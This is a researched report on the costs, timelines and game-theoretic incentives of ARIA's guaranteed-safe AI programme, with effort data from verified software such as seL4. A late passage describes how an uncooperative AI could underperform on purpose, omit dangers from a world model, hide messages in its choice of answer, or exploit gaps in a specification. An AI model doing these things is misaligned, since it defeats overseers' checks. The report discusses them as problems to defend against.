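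The two versions of the financial target use different measures, so the newer, smaller figure is not necessarily a lower target. Dalrymple wanted an application whose total future value, after costs, would be billions of pounds. Ammann wants applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once in full use. An application could meet both targets, since £300 million a year for 20 years is worth about £4.3 billion today at a discount rate of 3.5%.

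Before the cancellation, ARIA had also intended the machine-learning organisation to take over maintenance of the code in autumn 2027, when the developers were due to finish. Ammann names no successor in the May 2026 thesis. Unless ARIA or someone else pays for maintenance, the £59 million may produce a platform that falls out of date soon after its first release.

### What £59 million buys in labour

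ARIA's calls do not give a headcount for the whole programme, but it can be roughly estimated. If a researcher costs £150,000 to £250,000 a year, including salary, office space and other overheads, £59 million would fund about 240 to 390 researcher-years, or roughly 70 to 110 people working full-time for three and a half years. The cost per researcher is an assumption, and ARIA has not endorsed these figures.

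On this calculation, the budget would pay for the labour of about 9 to 16 projects the size of seL4, at 25 person-years each. That is also more than the 200 person-years implied by Scher and Thiergart's rating of the technical innovation that provably safe AI still needs. Neither comparison means that £59 million is enough, because a kernel is much simpler than a grid and the rating did not cover putting the innovation into practice.

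The calculation leaves out computing, equipment, security, legal work and ARIA's own staff. Computing alone can change the answer a great deal. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA expected teams to budget up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle. A fifteen-month project has about eight cycles, so computing could cost £1.6 million, which is more than half the budget of a three-person team with a £3 million award.

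Such a team provides 3.75 person-years of work, so its award works out to £800,000 per person-year. At that rate, £59 million would fund about 74 person-years. The 2025 planning grants funded five teams of one or two people for three and a half months, which is between 1.5 and 2.9 person-years in total. If ARIA spent the full £1 million on these grants, it paid at least £340,000 per person-year.

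The smaller teams may still get as much done, because the computing budget pays for AI systems to search for proofs, work that specialists once had to do by hand. Three people with £1.6 million of computing may verify more software than ten people without it, although only the projects' results can show whether they do. Researcher-years are therefore a poor measure for the cybersecurity teams, though a reasonable one for the theory projects, where people do most of the thinking.

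### A first step and the whole cost

ARIA set its £59 million budget before anyone knew how long a useful world model would be or how many proofs it would need. The budget is good evidence of what one public funder would pay to find out whether the approach can work, but it gives little indication of what the approach would cost if it did, because ARIA deliberately funded only the early work. ARIA supports research that it thinks is unlikely to happen without its help, and hopes that others will pay for what follows.

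The cybersecurity awards have the same limit. Each team receives about £3 million to build and verify components, and ARIA may offer more once the work is ready to be developed for real use. Companies that adopt the software would then have to install it, train their staff and maintain it. The £22 million does not cover those costs or the cost of developing the general AI models that the teams use.

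ARIA's estimate of the benefits of success is far larger than any budget. It started with a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, assumed that 30% to 40% of the losses came from purely technical attacks, and concluded that a robust defence would be worth at least £1 trillion a year. This is a reason to fund the work, but it doesn't show how much a solution would cost. It also assumes that the defence would work and that almost everyone would adopt it, which a few verified components cannot achieve.

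The programme's deadline, the end of 2027, also applies only to the first step. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple said ARIA's research could open up new options for safety and governance in 3 to 10 years, and the deadline falls near the start of that range. For the full effort to make powerful AI safe, he used longer periods of 10, 13 and 30 years.

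## The Safeguarded AI model of how many years are affordable

The periods of 10, 13 and 30 years come from a model in the 2024 thesis, the most explicit published treatment of time in guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how long the world could restrict advanced AI to guaranteed systems before the leading players would rather race. The model therefore gives a limit on how long the work may take, not an estimate of how long it will take.

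### Two players and four outcomes

Two players, such as rival countries or companies, each choose between a safe design and "mainstream" AI. A player who chooses the safe design uses advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. This lasts for T years, until those systems protect society well enough for people to release unrestricted AI safely. During those years, the player earns a share α₀ of the profit that unrestricted AI would bring.

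Dalrymple made these assumptions for his main figure:

- Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident so bad that it no longer matters who won the race. For a safe design the chance is 0.6%.
- If only one player chooses the safe design, that player has a 5% chance of finishing first. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- A player who loses to a mainstream rival keeps 10% of what the winner gets. One who loses to a safe rival keeps at least 99%, because the safe project would share its benefits internationally.
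- An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning with mainstream AI that works as intended is worth 1.

With a safe period of 10 years and an income share of 16.9%, each player can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player who races against a cautious rival gets 0.51. The racer wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which gives 0.475. The rest comes from the few cases where the cautious rival finishes first and shares the benefits. Since 0.66 is more than 0.51, neither player gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping. But against a rival who races, racing is better, because 0.28 is more than 0.08.

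### What a delay costs

The 0.66 depends on how much of AI's value a player keeps by waiting. Dalrymple assumed that unrestricted AI would bring in the same income every year for ever, and that people value each year's income slightly less than the previous year's. His discount rate was the US federal funds rate at the time, 5.33%, so a pound next year is worth γ = 1/1.0533, or about 95p, today.

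Income after year T then makes up a fraction γᵀ of the total value, and income before year T makes up the remaining 1 − γᵀ. A player who chooses the safe design earns only α₀ of the early part but all of the later part. The share of the total value kept is therefore:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

This agrees with the formula in the thesis, which Dalrymple derived by integrating discounted income over time. The accompanying text calls α a loss, but the formula gives the share that remains.

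Over periods of around 10 years, speed matters more than income. For 10 years, γᵀ is 0.595, and an income share of 16.9% adds 0.169 × 0.405, or 0.068, which brings the total to 66%. With no income at all, a player would still keep about 59%. Finishing a year early would raise the total by 2.6 percentage points, as much as increasing the income share from 16.9% to about 23%.

### When cooperation pays

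The share kept determines which of three well-known games the players are in.

**Deadlock** occurs when α is below about 28%. Both players would rather race each other than both wait, so neither has a reason to agree to wait.

The game is a **prisoner's dilemma** when α is between 28% and about 50.5%. Both players would be better off if both waited, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. An agreement to wait would therefore need outside enforcement.

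Above 50.5%, the players are in a **stag hunt**, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each player wants to cooperate if the other will, and to race otherwise. Cooperation is stable once both trust that it will happen, but a race is also stable.

Dalrymple plotted three combinations of time and income. The table also includes the limits he gave elsewhere in the thesis, which are under 15 years and over 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

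| Case | Years | Income share | Value kept | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Exactly at the stated limits | 15 | 5% | 49% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | Stag hunt |

Dalrymple's thesis gives three values for the income share in the last case: 20% in a written description of the figure, 16.9% in the appendix and 16.6% in a later caption. The difference hardly matters, since 20% would raise the value kept only to 68%.

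The stated limits are slightly too loose. If guaranteed systems earn 5% of what unrestricted AI could, the safe period has to be shorter than about 14.2 years for cooperation to be worthwhile, and a 15-year period requires about 8.6%. With no income the limit is 13.1 years, so meeting the 5% target adds only about one year. Above 50.5%, cooperation would be worthwhile however long the safe period lasted.

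A modest demonstration could matter because players act on what they believe rather than on the facts, and Dalrymple thought most people believed that guaranteed safety would take too long and earn too little. A convincing proof of concept would move them from deadlock to a stag hunt, even if they remained more pessimistic than the facts justified. A supporter's post from February 2024, *Davidad's provably safe AI architecture*, named this shift in incentives as a key motivation for the work.

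### How the limit moves

Dalrymple called the 50% accident probability "minimally confident" because it lies halfway between certainty that an accident will happen and certainty that it won't. It is not a forecast, but the limit on delay depends heavily on it. Under his other assumptions, cooperation is worthwhile when the share of value kept is at least slightly higher than the chance that mainstream AI avoids an accident. Someone who thinks mainstream AI is 90% likely to avoid one would therefore accept only a very short delay.

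This table shows the longest safe period for which cooperation is worthwhile, with 5% of the income and all other assumptions unchanged. The 1% column uses a rate from Dalrymple's separate calculation for the distant future.

| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | Limit at a 5.33% discount rate | Limit at a 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 years | 10 years |
| 30% | 7.1 years | 37 years |
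| 50% | 14.2 years | 74 years |
| 70% | 25 years | 133 years |

In the separate calculation, he fixed the safe period at 10 years and varied the accident probability. At 1%, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the accident probability reaches about 9%. When that probability is above about 90%, the safe design is better whatever the rival does, a case he called "no conflict". At 5.33%, with nearly the same income share, the stag hunt begins only at an accident probability of about 34%.

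The discount rate therefore matters as much as any fact about verification. The federal funds rate is a short-term interest rate that the US central bank changes often. At 3%, the 14.2-year limit would become about 25 years. The assumption of constant income also raises the estimated cost of delay. If income from AI grew by 4.3% a year, most of its value would lie further in the future, and the 5.33% rate would give the same limits as a 1% rate with constant income.

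### What counts as a loss

The payoff scale also makes waiting look bad. It assigns 0 to an accident and to safe design work that never ends and never earns anything, so a future in which people live without advanced AI counts as no better than a catastrophe. Few governments would agree with that, though it may suit an investor comparing profits.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar game with a different scale. Life without superintelligent AI is worth 0, winning the race has a positive value, and doom has a negative value. Cooperation becomes stable when the probability of doom exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the size of the loss from doom. This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

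Applying the nine-to-one valuation to Dalrymple's model raises the limit from less than two years to more than 50, assuming a 10% chance of an accident, 5% of the income and a 5.33% discount rate. The gain from haste is then small compared with the loss from an accident. However, a commenter on the post pointed out that leaders who expect superintelligent AI to save them from dying of old age may value speed far more than a calculation about national interests would suggest.

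This disagreement also affects how much value must be given up for safety, which the sceptical reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post called the "needed tax". In Dalrymple's most hopeful case, the tax is the 34% of AI's total value that players lose by waiting. Whether they consider that a lot to give up depends on how bad they think an accident would be.

### Trust over a decade

In a stag hunt, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. At 10 years and 16.9% of the income, a player should choose the safe design only if the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. At 13 years and 6%, that threshold rises to 87%, because a player gains little by cooperating and loses a lot if the rival doesn't. If players are only 75% confident in each other, the limit at 5% of the income falls from 14.2 years to 11.4.

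More players make this harder. If a player had five rivals who decided independently, and one defector were enough to start a race, the player would need to be about 97% confident that each rival would not defect in the 13-year case, or 89% in the 10-year case. Dalrymple chose two players to get the simplest game that contained the main considerations, but real agreements would involve several countries and companies.

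*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, presents a similar two-country model. Each country develops AI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and acceleration by either imposes a shared risk on both. Cooperation can be stable when the expected harm from that risk exceeds what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If a cautious country has a 5% chance of beating an accelerating one, as in Dalrymple's model, the expected harm has to exceed 45% of the difference in value between finishing first and second.

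They then let the countries choose again in each round until one of them develops artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Income before the breakthrough matters more in this version. When the breakthrough is unlikely in any one round, countries depend on that income for a long time, so cooperation is easier to sustain if the cautious path provides more of it. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival cheats. This threat works only if the country can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

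Repeated choices can also make a race less stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled a race between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome. Adding repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike increased the instability, although accumulating risks to both sides could create conditions for cooperation. These results matter for a safe period of ten years or more because either player could change course many times during it, whereas in Dalrymple's model each player makes one irreversible choice.

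### Where the years come from

Dalrymple put the 10, 13 and 30 years into the model as assumptions and did not calculate them from a list of tasks, a number of staff or a rate of progress. A schedule needs a critical path, which is the chain of dependent tasks that determines the earliest possible finish. The thesis lists the shortest critical path for starting each area of research as an open question. The point labelled "reality" is therefore a hope about a successful programme. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning award on which that programme partly depended.

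It is also unclear when the T years begin. In the figure they are years of research and development, but in the formula they are years in which players give up income. Research done before an agreement costs players no income from restricted AI, so it should not count towards the limit. Dalrymple's earlier roadmap called for an international consortium by 2029. If the period began then, 14 years would end in 2043.

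Faster progress in AI has left less time to prepare without losing income. The formula assumes that unrestricted AI could earn its full income from the first day of the safe period. In 2024, anyone who expected such AI to be many years away could treat those years as free preparation time. As that AI gets closer, the same delay means losing more income, although better AI may also speed up the modelling and proving.

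Ammann left the model out of the May 2026 thesis. Her doubts about timely international agreement weaken the claim that a successful demonstration would be enough to bring about cooperation. They are consistent with the model's mathematics, because a race is also a stable outcome of a stag hunt.

The model is still useful for testing other people's schedules. Scher and Thiergart estimate that provably safe AI would take 3 to 15 years, a range almost entirely below the 14.2-year limit, but their estimate covers only design and implementation. The safe period must also include the time finished systems need to make society resilient. If that took five years and all the work happened after an agreement, design and implementation could take at most about nine years, even with complete trust between the players.

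## What the estimates assume about AI automation

The low estimates for guaranteed-safe AI assume that people will mostly read the code and that AI systems will do the rest of the work. Verifying a million lines of code by hand would take thousands of person-years at seL4's rate, while reading them three times would take about ten person-years.

The comparison with the Large Hadron Collider shows how heavily the estimates depend on AI automation. Kolly and Segerie describe AI systems searching two million scientific papers for material to use in the world model, although only a handful contain crucial information. If specialists did the search and spent a day on each paper, it would take about 9,000 person-years and cost £1.8 billion at £200,000 per person-year. At a week per paper, it would cost about £9 billion, more than the collider.

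### The AI in each plan

The assumption that AI will do some of the work appears in davidad's 2022 plan, Kolly and Segerie's 2023 account of it, Dalrymple's 2024 thesis and Ammann's May 2026 thesis. Both the AI they rely on and the work they leave to people changed between 2022 and 2026.

| Date | AI that the plan relies on | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI "modellers" that write the world model and "elicitors" that help write the specification | Reviewing the model much as programmers review code, and deciding whether to deploy the result |
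| 2023 | Language models close to human level in general ability | Checking the world model line by line and giving high-level guidance |
| 2024 | Leading AI models with extra training for each task | Auditing every change to the world model and specification |
| 2026 | Large fleets of AI agents | Steering the agents with a small team, and auditing specifications and assumptions |

ARIA now relies on general AI models instead of training its own. As evidence for the fleets, Ammann cites an ordinary programming test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The test did not involve proofs or models of the physical world.

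### What AI would do in each task

For world models, Dalrymple's 2024 thesis called for AI of roughly human ability. This AI would extract physical quantities from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, find equations in papers, correct inconsistent data and propose new equations from measurements alone. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers may be unable to write adequate models by hand for AI that deals directly with the economy or an ecosystem. Language models could instead write them as programs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this method to scale because AI does most of the modeling, but they name predictive accuracy as a main difficulty.

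The AI must also learn modelling languages in which few examples exist. The annex to Kolly and Segerie's post suggests creating more by having a language model describe existing formal models in English, then training it to turn the descriptions back into formal models. This produces training data cheaply, but only for the kinds of system that people have already modelled.

AI can help less with specifications, because people have to supply the content. The elicitors in the 2022 plan would translate wishes into formal language and look for outcomes that satisfy every written rule but that people would hate. For example, a grid controller might meet a limit on total blackout hours by always cutting off the same district. People would then have to notice the unfairness and agree on a better rule. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be very accurate when a strong AI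 is planning against it, since the AI could exploit small differences between the rule and its purpose. Better AI could therefore raise the cost of writing specifications even as it lowers the cost of proofs.

The search for proofs is the safest task to automate, because under the 2022 plan AI could affect only the efficiency of the search, not the correctness of the answer. Kolly and Segerie explain in their annex how to train such a system. Engineers record the choices that an existing verification program makes using its hand-written search rules, and train a language model to imitate those choices. They then replace the rules with the model and reward it for solving problems quickly.

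AI would also train controllers to be easy to verify. In one method from the 2024 thesis, the verifier searches for a situation where the controller breaks the specification. The training program adds that situation to its examples, and the cycle repeats until a proof succeeds. Engineers can also shrink the controller's neural network by removing connections or training a smaller network to copy it. Kolly and Segerie reported that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But they found that verification still worked only in simple environments for controllers that learn by trial and error, and they were unsure whether it could scale up within a few years. The low estimates also assume that an easily verified controller will perform well enough that someone will want it.

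### Ammann's case for relying on AI

Ammann defended these assumptions in a reply to critics in early 2025. She accepted that guaranteed-safe AI could be ready in time only if people produced formal models and specifications substantially faster than in the past, but argued that AI progress could provide much of that speedup.

Her main proposal was an assistant for mathematical modelling, similar to the coding assistants programmers already used. It would draft parts of a model, suggest edits and point out consequences that would surprise the author, because a surprise may reveal a mistake. Other AI systems could search the scientific literature for competing hypotheses and estimate how well the evidence supports each one.

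As evidence, Ammann cited WorldCoder, a system in which a language model works out how an environment behaves and writes the rules as a program. She noted that this line of research had progressed without large sums of money. But WorldCoder's environments were small, such as puzzles on a grid, so it is only an early sign that AI could model a power network.

She also cited miniF2F, a set of 488 mathematics problems from school, university and competitions, written in formal language. The best success rate had risen from 26% to 63% within a year, as developers trained language models by having a proof assistant check their attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9% in April 2025, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover passed 99% that July, so the test is now too easy to separate the strongest systems.

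The miniF2F results support the assumption about proofs but not the one about world models. A person has already written the formal statement of each problem, and the AI only has to prove it. Ammann used the figures mainly to argue that AI could transform cybersecurity, which requires much less modelling of the world.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson made the opposing case in 2024. He accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but argued that the hardest problems come earlier, in modelling the world and specifying what is safe. He concluded that formal verification was very unlikely in the near term to give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats.

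Dickson started from the premise that a proof covers symbols, not the objects they describe. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out errors in the computer's design, but not a faulty transistor or a failed landing. One analysis of Mars missions attributed about 20% of the risk of failure to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80%.

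Ammann replied that a model can be reliable without being exact, for example by giving only an upper limit of 50 for a temperature. Omohundro gave the example of bridges, which engineers build safely using simplified rules. Another participant objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that an AI that wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still find a way. If so, people would have to strengthen the rules against a hostile designer, in addition to having AI translate today's engineering manuals into formal language.

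Biology was Dickson's main example of a system too complex to model. He argued that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating it in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made up of two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann answered that, to show that a virus cannot infect people, a verifier could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pairing lets the virus in. This would avoid simulating the body. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and she conceded that her wider plan for biological defence was too hard for current tools. Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesisers make only sequences on an approved list. The machines would need no model of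 the body, but the experts who approve the list would still have to judge which sequences are safe. For chatbots, another of Dickson's examples, Ammann agreed that a formal definition of safety seemed out of reach.

Dickson also argued that even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world. In 2024, Google scientists mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and people still had to correct its errors by hand. Ammann answered that only exact predictions need complete measurements, and that a model can allow for a range of starting conditions, although a wider range makes the controller more cautious.

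A buyer also has to know that the machine they bought matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing fault or secret back door. Dickson expected this to require intensive, continuous physical inspection, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept. Ammann proposed cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but agreed that people must also be able to trust the hardware. Cheaper proofs would not remove the cost of inspectors or secure hardware.

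Ammann recommends the approach only for systems that scientists understand well and that remain predictable after small disturbances, such as grids and supply chains. Most of Dickson's examples fall outside those fields, so Dickson's objections are weaker against a cost estimate for a grid controller than against Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that provably safe systems could counter every catastrophic risk from AI.

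### Whether the help would come too late

Dickson's remaining objection was that AI good enough to build the models might arrive only when the danger does. He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches human experts. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and brain mapping and were still far from the models he thought necessary, so he doubted that adding many more in software form would be enough. He thought AI far beyond human ability might succeed, but that by then it would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro had themselves raised a similar concern. They wrote that AI might need at least human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into readable code.

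The comparison with human effort underestimates how much work a large number of AI agents can do. A hundred thousand agents working at an expert's pace would do a million hours of work in ten hours. Dickson's argument is stronger where progress depends on laboratories, because extra agents don't help until the measurements they need to analyse are available.

Kolly and Segerie liked the plan but had the same worry. They thought the modellers would need more ability than it takes to publish at a leading machine-learning conference, and that AI with this ability could begin to improve itself. The plan could fail quickly if human-level AI came sooner than expected or the major laboratories failed to agree on the necessary pause. In 2022 davidad had argued that if one of the plan's hypotheses proved false, people would find out before deploying anything, so the plan would fail without causing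 a catastrophe. That is a reason to try it, but a failed attempt would still take up years that people might have used for other work.

Ammann replied that the necessary skills were already appearing in programming assistants and mathematics tests, without a sudden leap in AI's power. She also intended guaranteed-safe AI for systems of limited ability, which could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new laws of physics by thought alone. On this view, AI can help build the safeguards before it reaches the most dangerous levels.

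The evidence since then supports her view on proofs, which AI systems now write at a level that once required specialists. The evidence is less clear for world models, which Dickson thought were the hardest part of the work. The dangers have also grown. Ammann's 2026 thesis cites AI's increasing skill at cyberattacks as a reason for urgency.

### Work that cheaper proofs leave to people

Automation can remove nearly all human work from a proof, but nothing can check a world model the way a proof checker checks a proof. Hatfield-Dodds made this point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the approach only moves the problem because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann agrees that people should not automate modelling completely, because an AI's mistakes or deliberate deception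 could then enter the guarantee unnoticed.

Automation can save only part of the labor, because people must still agree on the specification and review the work. Suppose a project needs 100 person-years, 80 for writing models and proofs and 20 for specification and review. Even if AI wrote all the models and proofs, the project would still need 20 person-years of human work.

The amount of review may even grow as AI writes more. If agents changed 5% of a million-line world model every month, and three people read each change at 200 lines an hour, review would take about six person-years every year. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a lighter check, in which people test whether a machine-learned model gives enough weight to theories they already trust. They rank this as less safe than a full audit by experts.

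In every version of the plan, people still review the specifications and assumptions, though AI could give them some help. In the discussion of the 2022 plan, davidad faced the objection that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He hoped AI assistants would help, but warned that reading their explanations would not replace understanding the formal text, because language models often gave false answers. Ammann's 2026 thesis proposes interfaces that direct reviewers to hidden assumptions, unusual cases and the decisions that matter most.

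The savings also depend on AI doing what people ask. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading AI models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". She expects AI agents to greatly speed up formal work without anyone trusting them blindly, but how much they can help depends on their reliability and how well their goals match people's.

A proof checker would reject a false proof from an uncooperative AI. It would not detect whether the AI had made too little effort or left a dangerous possibility out of the world model, so people would have to review the work more closely. An AI could also hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. Ammann's remedy is to require a further proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or refuse. This adds to the work of proving. Most of Scher and Thiergart's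 forecast range falls after 2030, and the longer the project takes, the longer its AI must remain steerable.

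## Recorded effort on software verified by people

Until about 2025, people did most of the work in large proofs about software, and programs filled in the routine steps. Some teams counted their hours, so their records show how much work verification takes without any assumption about AI. These teams verified small programs, usually a few thousand lines long, running on hardware that engineers already understood well.

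### Where the effort on seL4 went

The operating-system kernel seL4 has an unusually complete record. Its developers started the design in April 2005 and finished the main proof in July 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) divides the work into parts and gives the effort for each.

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification defines what each operation must do. An executable specification, which the team derived from a prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code that runs. One proof shows that the executable specification behaves only in ways the abstract specification allows, and a second shows the same for the C code relative to the executable specification. Together the proofs establish functional correctness, meaning the C code never departs from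 the abstract specification.

The first proof took 8 person-years and the second just under 3. About 80% of the work on the first went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, every pointer the kernel might use must lead to an object of the right kind. Adding an invariant takes a lot of work because the team has to show that every operation preserves it, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

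| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable tools and proof libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Correctness proofs specific to seL4 | 11 |
| Proof of a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |
| Model of the kernel's configuration, with proof | 2 |

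The first four rows cover the original project and add up to 22.7 person-years. The later proofs raise the total to 31.2.

Nearly half of the 20 or so person-years of proof work went into tools that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that verifying a similar new kernel by the same method would take 6 person-years, or 8 including the kernel itself. Trustworthy Systems gives a looser figure of less than 10. Both estimates come from the developers and assume that people with the same experience would do the work.

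The later security proofs are better evidence that early work can pay off, because the team measured the effort those proofs took. The team spent 7.4 person-months proving integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission. They estimated that this would have taken about ten times as long without the correctness proof, which let them reason about the short abstract specification instead of the C code. They spent 40.7 person-months proving confidentiality, which means that a program cannot read or infer another's data without permission. They thought a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

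### The price of a line

The original project cost $362 per line of code, or about $3.1 million in total. Klein and colleagues put the cost of a repeat at $127 per line. For comparison, they cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing the security of products. Even level 7, the highest, does not require a proof that connects the code to the design. (The team's first paper, from 2009, gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 per line, which the later one corrects as a typing error.)

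The comparison slightly favours seL4, because a certification budget also covers outside evaluation, and a proof does not certify a product. It still shows that conventional high-assurance software was already expensive enough for formal proof to compete on price.

Proof compares less well on cost with ordinary good engineering. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, conclude that verification cost about five times as much. microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, puts it at two to three times as much. The difference depends largely on whether work on the tools is included. With the tools, seL4 took 22.7 person-years, nearly six times the 4 that a standard estimating program gives for an unverified kernel of its size. Without them, it took 13.7,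 little more than twice the 6 that a German team spent on Pistachio, a comparable unverified kernel.

The team also accepted delays in handling interrupts (urgent signals from hardware) about ten times longer than seemed achievable, because shorter delays would have made the proof harder. The kernel would have needed more points at which it could pause, and each would have required new invariants that were hard to prove.

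Verification uncovered 144 defects in the C code that testing had missed, many of them simple typing errors. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 others before verification began in earnest.

The effort figures are for a limited guarantee. The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as the model describes, and the model leaves out caches, the start-up process and the timing of operations. One program might therefore still obtain another's secrets by measuring how long something takes. Removing an assumption takes more work. For example, the team originally assumed that the compiler was correct, and spent 2 person-years on a proof that made this assumption unnecessary.

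### What later changes cost

A verified program needs a new proof whenever it changes. Klein and colleagues (2014) could not give a general estimate of the effort this takes, but they recorded several cases.

Small improvements that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and about a week to prove. The effort rose steeply when a change affected the rest of the kernel. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months of programming and 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof. These features changed 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37%, and the new proofs took about 32% as much effort as the verification already done.

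The worst case involved much less code. The developers added single-use permissions to reply, to make a common kind of request faster. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke invariants that much of the kernel relied on.

These records matter for the upkeep of a guaranteed-safe AI system. A local correction to a world model might take little work to re-verify, but a small change to an assumption that many proofs share could take far more work than its length suggests. Nobody has to fix bugs in code that provably matches its specification, so that common type of maintenance disappears.

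### Other finished systems

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) collected the sizes and development times of eight verified systems from the papers that described them. The table uses its figures except those for seL4. The paper lists 13 person-years of work on seL4 alongside 480,000 lines of proof, but the line count includes later proofs that were not part of that work. The original correctness proofs had 165,000 handwritten lines.

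| System | Purpose | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Operating-system kernel | 8,700 | 165,000 | 13, plus 9 on tools |
| CompCert | C compiler | 42,000 with proof | Included | 3 |
| FSCQ | File system that survives crashes | 24,000 with proof | Included | Under 5 |
| CertiKOS | Kernel for running virtual machines | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC | Cryptographic code | 407 | 14,400 | Not given |
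| RockSalt | Safety checker for a browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 |
| Nucleus | Memory recycler | 6,000 with proof | Included | 0.75 |
| Quark | Web browser | 5,500 with proof | Included | 0.5 |

Code length is a poor guide to effort in this table. CertiKOS averaged about 2,000 lines of verified code per person-year, while RockSalt may have averaged as few as 50. Output varies much less when code and proof are counted together, from about 5,000 to 20,000 lines per person-year if FSCQ and RockSalt took close to their upper limits. The cost of a project therefore depends mostly on how much proof it needs.

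The C compiler CompCert needed much less proof than the seL4 kernel, although companies use both. Xavier Leroy of the French research institute INRIA wrote CompCert and proved that the machine code it produces behaves like the original C program. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One sentence can describe what a correct compiler does, but a correct kernel needs a long description. A compiler also works in stages, so Leroy could write a separate proof for each of CompCert's more than ten stages.

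CompCert also shows why it matters which parts of a system a proof covers. In 2011, the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including CompCert, after testing them on random programs. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the model of the hardware. Testing that used six years of computer time found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

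The figures for CertiKOS depend on the version. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), another post by Heiser (microkerneldude), gives 6,500 lines of code and 95,000 lines of proof, evidently for a larger version than the one that took a person-year. The ratio of proof to code is about 15 for this version, compared with about 9 for the smaller one.

The same post covers Ironclad, whose developers used Dafny, a programming language with a solver that searches for many of the proof steps automatically. Ironclad has 33,000 lines of proof for 7,000 lines of code, a quarter of seL4's ratio. IronFleet, a verified distributed system (one in which several computers work together), was also written in Dafny. Klein and colleagues (2017) list it among recent breakthroughs in verifying practical software. In April 2025, Heiser, who was discussing conventional solvers rather than language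 models, thought solvers had almost no chance of soon verifying anything as complex as seL4.

All these projects succeeded, so an estimate based only on them leaves out the money spent on unsuccessful attempts and makes verification look cheaper than it was. Klein and colleagues (2014) describe several such attempts. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent 5 person-years on a secure version of the operating system Unix in the 1970s and completed 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. A German project abandoned its attempt to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, and instead demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised program.

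### HACMS and the verified helicopter

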